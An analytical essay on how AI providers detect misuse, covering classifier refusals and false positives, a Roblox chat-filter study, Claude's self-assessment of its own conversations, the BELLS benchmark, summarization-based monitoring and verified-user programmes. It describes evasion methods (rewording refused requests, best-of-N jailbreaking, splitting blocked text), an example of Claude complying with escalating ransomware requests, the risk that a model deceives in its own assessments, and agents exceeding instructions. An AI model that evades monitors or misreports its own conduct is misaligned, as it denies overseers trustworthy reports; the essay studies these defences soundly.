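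Anthropic gave the reason in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can target a narrower set of requests "with very few false positives". The spam filters Lowd and Meek studied had a similar weakness once spammers could send test emails. If attackers can learn from every refusal what the safeguard blocks, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more from honest users.

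Hiding the verdict has a serious disadvantage for the same honest users. The developer would get a worse answer about her bug without knowing anything had gone wrong, so she couldn't rephrase the question, use another model or complain.

Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging developers who build on Claude for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, according to its *Refusals and fallback*. The charge applies to biology, the development of competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. As of September 2026, Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories. It doesn't charge for early refusals in cybersecurity, presumably because it would be charging too many legitimate users. The page gives no false-positive rates for any category.

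### False alarms that continue in the same conversation

When a message-level detector wrongly flags a message, the user loses one answer, but a detector that reads the whole conversation may flag the next message too, because the text that caused the alarm is still there. If the developer's question triggers a false alarm at turn 20 of a 50-turn conversation, in the worst case she loses the better model's answers for that turn and the 30 after it.

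*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, warns that resending a refused request to the same model only triggers another block, because the refused content remains in the conversation history. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history entirely, and says that refusals will continue if they don't.

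For developers who have turned on automatic switching, once a conversation moves to an older model, Anthropic's system sends later requests directly to that model for about an hour, without trying the first model. Anthropic says this saves developers from paying for attempts that "would predictably be declined again". In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the older model unless the user switches back.

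A classifier can therefore block a harmless follow-up question because of an earlier false alarm. None of these documents gives the share of follow-up questions blocked this way. The effect is probably strongest when later turns stay on the flagged subject, as they would if the developer went on to fix her bug.

The recommended remedies also affect the evidence that could show her purpose is legitimate. If she deletes only the flagged question, the hour of ordinary work remains, and a classifier can use it to interpret her next attempt. If she clears the whole history, her next question about the bug comes with no record of the program or of how she found the bug. She also has to explain the program to the model again.

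Editing also helps attackers. Anthropic says that changing the earlier message before retrying often helps, and this is true whether or not the flag was correct. An attacker can reword a request until it passes, and the final conversation will contain no trace of the failed attempts. If a classifier uses only the current transcript, the user's history will look more innocent than it was.

For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also uses information from outside the transcript. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "a range of account trust signals" among the things the company considers to block fewer legitimate requests, but doesn't specify what these signals are or how much they count.

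### What a message filter missed on Roblox

In chat between people, outsiders can watch a deployed filter at work. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan, et al., 2026) examines the automated filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. The filter replaces forbidden text with hash signs before other players see it. The researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used text-recognition software to extract about two million messages from 105,214 players. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or about 4.3%.

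The researchers then grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. Much of the harm they found was visible only when the messages were read together. A player might ask another's age, then where they live and which other apps they use. Each question is common among children making friends, but the sequence can be an adult's attempt to move a child away from the moderated chat. The filter was better at catching single explicit words than sequences like this.

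Players also learned from the masking how to get around the filter. The team read 12,612 messages from 94 players whose messages the filter had masked repeatedly. After seeing hash signs, these players split the blocked text over several lines, respelled it, or tried different versions until one got through. They could see immediately whether an attempt had worked, which allowed the kind of probing that Anthropic had worried about.

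The team needed its own detector to find harmful conversations among so many. Two annotators labelled 2,000 random conversations and settled disagreements by discussion. Excluding 33 that weren't in English left 287 unsafe conversations and 1,680 safe ones. The team used these to compare four open language models and chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it gave worked examples.

The chosen model caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only a little under a third of its alarms were correct. Since about 15% of the labelled conversations were unsafe, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. Reading 50 lines at a time was therefore not enough to make the detector precise. Misuse is likely to be far rarer on a chatbot than in this dataset. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, a detector with these error rates would raise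 more than 3,000 false alarms for each correct one.

The model could choose among four labels, from "Absolutely SAFE" to "Absolutely UNSAFE", and part of the problem was that the test counted every label except "Absolutely SAFE" as an alarm. For the main analysis, the researchers used only conversations labelled "Absolutely UNSAFE". They read 440 of these and rejected 118, or 27%. The error rate varied greatly by subject. They rejected 41 of 80 conversations flagged for sexual content, but only 3 of 40 flagged for attempts to move the conversation to another platform.

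The team picked a set number of flagged conversations from each category and stopped reading once it saw no new patterns, so the 27% isn't an estimate for all flagged conversations. Some of the paper's totals also disagree. The text gives 7,254 unsafe conversations, while a table lists 5,208 labeled "Absolutely UNSAFE".

The model's instructions probably also caused some of the false alarms, because they required it to treat mild swearing and any talk about being gay or lesbian as clearly unsafe. A detector that follows such a rule will flag harmless conversations no matter how much context it has, just as Fable 5's classifiers blocked high-school biology.

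The researchers' model made all these errors. The study didn't measure how often Roblox's own filter masks harmless messages, which would have been hard because the recordings show hash signs in place of the original text. The study is good evidence that a filter can miss harm that builds up over several messages, but it doesn't show whether a filter that reads the conversation would mask fewer harmless messages.

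Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging conversations instead of single messages. They acknowledge that this would take too much computing power for millions of players, so they suggest using a slower, more capable model only for players whose messages the filter has already masked many times. Under that plan, a child whose harmless messages the filter often masks would be among the first to face closer monitoring.

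## Later review, account records and verified users: evidence from deployed systems

Players on Roblox could test the filter because it masked forbidden words immediately. If a company answers first and reviews the conversation later, attackers don't learn which message raised the alarm. A false alarm also does less harm at first, because it takes up a reviewer's time instead of interrupting a user's work. Later review can still stop a fraud that takes thousands of messages, but an attacker who needs only one answer will already have it.

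Hiding the verdict matters most when attackers can try again. Suppose a detector flags 87.5% of harmful attempts and its errors are independent. An attacker needs only one missed attempt to get past the detector if it blocks what it flags, but escapes later review only if the detector misses every attempt.

| Attempts | At least one gets past a blocker | None flagged in later review |
|---|---|---|
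| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 74% | almost 0% |

Real errors aren't independent, because rewordings of one trick tend to fool a detector together, so the true gap would be smaller.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has used a form of later review called self-assessment since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

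Two articles on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) and *难怪Claude突然封号！* (2026), describe the method and Anthropic's tests in more detail. Users never see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation. In one example, a user mentions a company security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder. Further requests turn the script into ransomware that spreads across a network. Claude complies every time, but in its assessment it labels the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and assigns the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refuses, and the conversation still gets a priority of 5.

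Self-assessment needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. While writing a reply, the model keeps the results of its earlier calculations in a KV cache, and the assessment reuses them. A separate guard model would have to process the whole conversation each time. Phoenix reports that the average assessment is about ten tokens long and adds under 2% to computing. Ten tokens are too few for a full explanation, so the average presumably reflects many harmless conversations that get a very short verdict.

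Claude learned to write the assessments in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, received Anthropic's detailed rules and produced assessments for Claude to copy. The examples paired violations with harmless requests that resemble them. Phoenix gives the example of scanning a hospital's servers, paired with a student's exam question about how vulnerabilities work. In many of the conversations, Claude complied with harmful requests. The team left those replies out of the training loss so Claude would learn to judge such conversations without learning to comply.

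The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs. Claude's assessments earned rewards on six points:

- a valid format
- the right verdict on whether the conversation broke the rules
- the right category of harm
- the right subcategory
- a correct record of whether Claude had refused
- a priority close to the teacher's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so an attack that fools both doesn't count as a miss, and a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive.

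At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 44% and 53% for the middle two and 96% for the largest. The 96% probably comes from different conversations than Fable 5's 78%, which Phoenix reports measuring on a sample of real traffic.

Claude could also recognise kinds of harm that it had not been trained on. When the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on those subjects barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. In use, about a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's rules didn't cover. These flags help the company find new forms of misuse, but they also give reviewers more cases in which they must first decide whether anything is wrong.

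It found one API customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, flags led the company to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. More than half of the offending organisations had not set off any other safeguard in the previous month, according to Phoenix. These cases are good evidence that self-assessment catches misuse the older classifiers miss, but they don't show how many honest organisations reviewers also had to examine.

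Anthropic also tried using the assessments to block attacks in real time. In a test with 24 harmful tasks, blocking cut the attacker's success rate only from 79% to 54%, or from 19 tasks to 13. When the assessments ran silently, they flagged 21 of the 24 attacks (the 87.5% in the table above). Phoenix's explanation is that a blocked attacker knows which request failed and can reword it until it passes. The sample is small, so the true percentages could differ a good deal. The silent flags also came after Claude had answered, so they would have prevented further misuse by the same people but not the attacks that had already succeeded.

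### General models as judges

Self-assessment relies on a large general model, while many products use small guard models built to detect misuse. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the two in early 2025 with a benchmark called BELLS. Its post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), reports that the general models performed much better. The researchers only asked these models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

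BELLS contains 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. Some specialised products detected little besides the jailbreaks. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including hacking and weapons. Specialised guards also flagged harmless questions, such as one about making hot chocolate, when they were placed inside a jailbreak template. The comparison was partly unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which were built to detect attacks on a model's instructions, not harmful subjects.

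The BELLS score gives half its weight to false positives, but only those on plainly worded harmless prompts. It excludes borderline prompts and harmless ones in jailbreak templates, on the grounds that these are ambiguous. The developer's question about her bug is ambiguous in the same way, so a high score doesn't mean a model would let her continue. The prompts also had no conversation history.

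Newer tests only partly support the 2025 result. Hu and colleagues at Zscaler trained a detector on many of the kinds of attack that appeared in the test, and it caught more attacks than Claude Opus 4.7 with fewer false alarms. In the Gemini study, a probe combined with a general model made fewer weighted errors than the general model alone. The 2025 result therefore seems to hold for ready-made guards facing unfamiliar attacks, but much less for detectors trained on the kinds of attack they will face. Self-assessment combines the two approaches by giving a large general model special training.

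Cost was a serious objection to using general models in 2025. The BELLS researchers conceded that a second model call could roughly double the computing cost and add delay. Reusing the KV cache removes most of that cost, but then the judge has to be the model that just answered.

### Whether a misled model can judge itself

That dependence is the main objection to the method. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that a small moderation model is at least independent of the pretext that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If an attacker has talked Claude into helping, a model with the same weights then has to detect the pretext. Phoenix reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge the risk that the model will be lenient about what it has just done. A model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also do so in its assessments.

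However, a model can comply with a request and still recognise it as harmful. In the BELLS evaluation, models classified prompts and separately answered the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of them, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half. These figures include prompts that a model called harmless but refused, so the share that it called harmful but answered is lower. Kwon also found that a probe could still detect the harmful request after the models had stopped refusing.

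Anthropic's training uses this gap by showing Claude many conversations in which it has already complied and rewarding it for reporting them. The 21 flags in 24 attacks suggest that the training works at least against attackers who weren't trying to fool the assessment. Now that Anthropic has described the method, attackers can also write messages aimed at the assessment, but they would have trouble improving those messages because they never see the score.

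A separate classifier is only partly independent, because it also reads the attacker's text, but it judges a conversation it took no part in. A researcher could measure how much this difference matters by giving the same transcripts to a second copy of Claude as quoted text and comparing its verdicts with the first copy's self-assessments. Neither copy could detect an impostor whose hour of debugging looked exactly like the developer's. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and outside checks that the model's own reasoning can't override.

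### From single flags to accounts

A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high to justify acting on a single flag. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, self-assessment at its reported rates would raise 78 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

According to Phoenix, Anthropic groups the day's flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. Suppose that three people, including a security engineer and a misuser, each have ten conversations in a day, and that errors are independent. The security engineer's false-alarm rate is 10%, as in the earlier illustration, where false alarms cluster on security work. All ten of the misuser's conversations are harmful.

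| Person | Chance of a flag per conversation | At least one flag | At least two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Security engineer | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| Misuser | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Requiring a second flag on the same day clears almost all the ordinary users, but a reviewer would still see the engineer's conversations about one day in four. Priority scores should help if her conversations score lower than real attacks. A misuser with only one harmful conversation a day would never collect two flags. Counting flags over a longer period would catch more of these misusers, but it would also give the engineer more time to collect flags.

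The outcome then depends on what the reviewer sees. Anthropic had already worked on this problem for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button looks the same whether it comes from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe Anthropic's solution:

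1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. It cites typical interactions and assigns a level of harm.
3. A person reads the reports with the highest levels. If the report seems to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

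In this design, account history can lower suspicion, but a person makes the decision. If the developer's question raised a flag, the report could show that she had worked on the same program for weeks. An attacker could create the same impression by filling an account with harmless work, and a random sample would then contain mostly harmless interactions. The citations limit this trick because they take the reviewer directly to the suspicious interactions.

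The method depends on accurate summaries. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough for deciding about harm and 98% complete enough. The team also measured the precision and recall of the final harm levels but published neither. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't mention them. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, which is a much easier test than a careful attacker would be.

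A mistake that survives human review can harm a user far more than one blocked answer. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. Users can't explain a flag they don't know about. The Phoenix article links self-assessment to developers' complaints about sudden account closures, but documents no case in which the assessment was wrong.

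### Keeping the records with the customer

Later review needs stored conversations, and many companies don't want an AI provider to keep theirs. Some had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each request and then discards it. Anthropic ended this option for most users of its strongest models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes until a version gets through. No employee can read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that the automated systems flag. Every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

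Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties restricting who may see their data. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. Flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations.

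The public beta began in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, and that a company can feed them into its existing security software. The monitoring also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to enter a database. As an example of an attack that requires combined records to detect, Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

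For someone like the developer, this arrangement could resolve a false alarm that no classifier can. Her employer knows whether she works on the program and may test it for weaknesses, while Anthropic can only infer this from what she types. Anthropic says in its announcement that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, and that customers in regulated industries wanted their own people to do the reviewing.

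Customers must now also provide the staff to sort the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If most alerts are false, a small security team may start to ignore them. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates that customers could use to estimate the workload.

Customer review suits cases where the suspect is an employee, an intruder or a malfunctioning agent. It would work poorly if the customer were running the attack, because the alert would go to the attacker. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to the technology site The Stack.

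### Verified users

An employer's knowledge is evidence from outside the conversation, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security professionals try to collect such evidence in advance. An impostor can produce any number of harmless messages with almost no effort or money, but getting each false identity takes money, time or a theft. If the company withdraws access after proven misuse, the attacker needs another false identity.

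Bayes' rule can give a rough estimate of how much verification should reduce suspicion, here using invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of honest security professionals have a verified account. If only one attacker in 1,000 has one, verified status divides the odds of misuse by 200, a score of −5.3. If one attacker in 50 can steal or buy one, it divides the odds by only 10, a score of −2.3. A harmless conversation could lower the odds as much even if one attacker in ten imitated honest users. Verification therefore loses most of its value if attackers can easily get verified accounts.

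Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An identity check at sign-up can't detect a later theft, but the account's history can help, because a thief's requests may differ sharply from months of earlier work. A long harmless record makes that difference easier to spot. However, if a system simply gives credit for good behaviour, the thief benefits from the owner's record. Comparing new requests with past ones can also produce a false alarm when the real owner changes jobs or starts a new project.

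A resold account is harder to detect in this way if the seller never used it for ordinary work, since there is no earlier pattern to compare against. A verified professional can also misuse their own account. Verification establishes who someone is and perhaps where they work, but the company still has to judge what they are doing.

One way to limit the damage is to approve a specific task instead of a person. In Anthropic's self-assessment system, an administrator can add an allowlist to the review instruction, stating for example that the work is authorised research on a named open-source system. As Phoenix describes it, Claude then clears work on the listed target and continues to flag attacks on anything else. The permission comes from outside the chat, so a user can't obtain it by writing a convincing story. Someone who took over the account would also be limited to the listed targets,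 as long as the assessment identifies the target correctly.

Anthropic also gives different users different versions of its model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says these safeguards allow it to offer the model's capabilities more broadly. A biologist with access to Mythos 5 would avoid many false alarms regardless of her conversation history. But her account would also be more valuable to steal, so monitoring such accounts is more important.

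Verification also takes time, which honest users have to spend before they see any benefit. The product engineer who complained about Claude Code in November, for example, turned to an open model instead. A large security company can go through the process once for a whole team, but it may never be worth the trouble for a programmer who meets one alarming bug a year. The conversation will often be the only evidence a classifier has about her.
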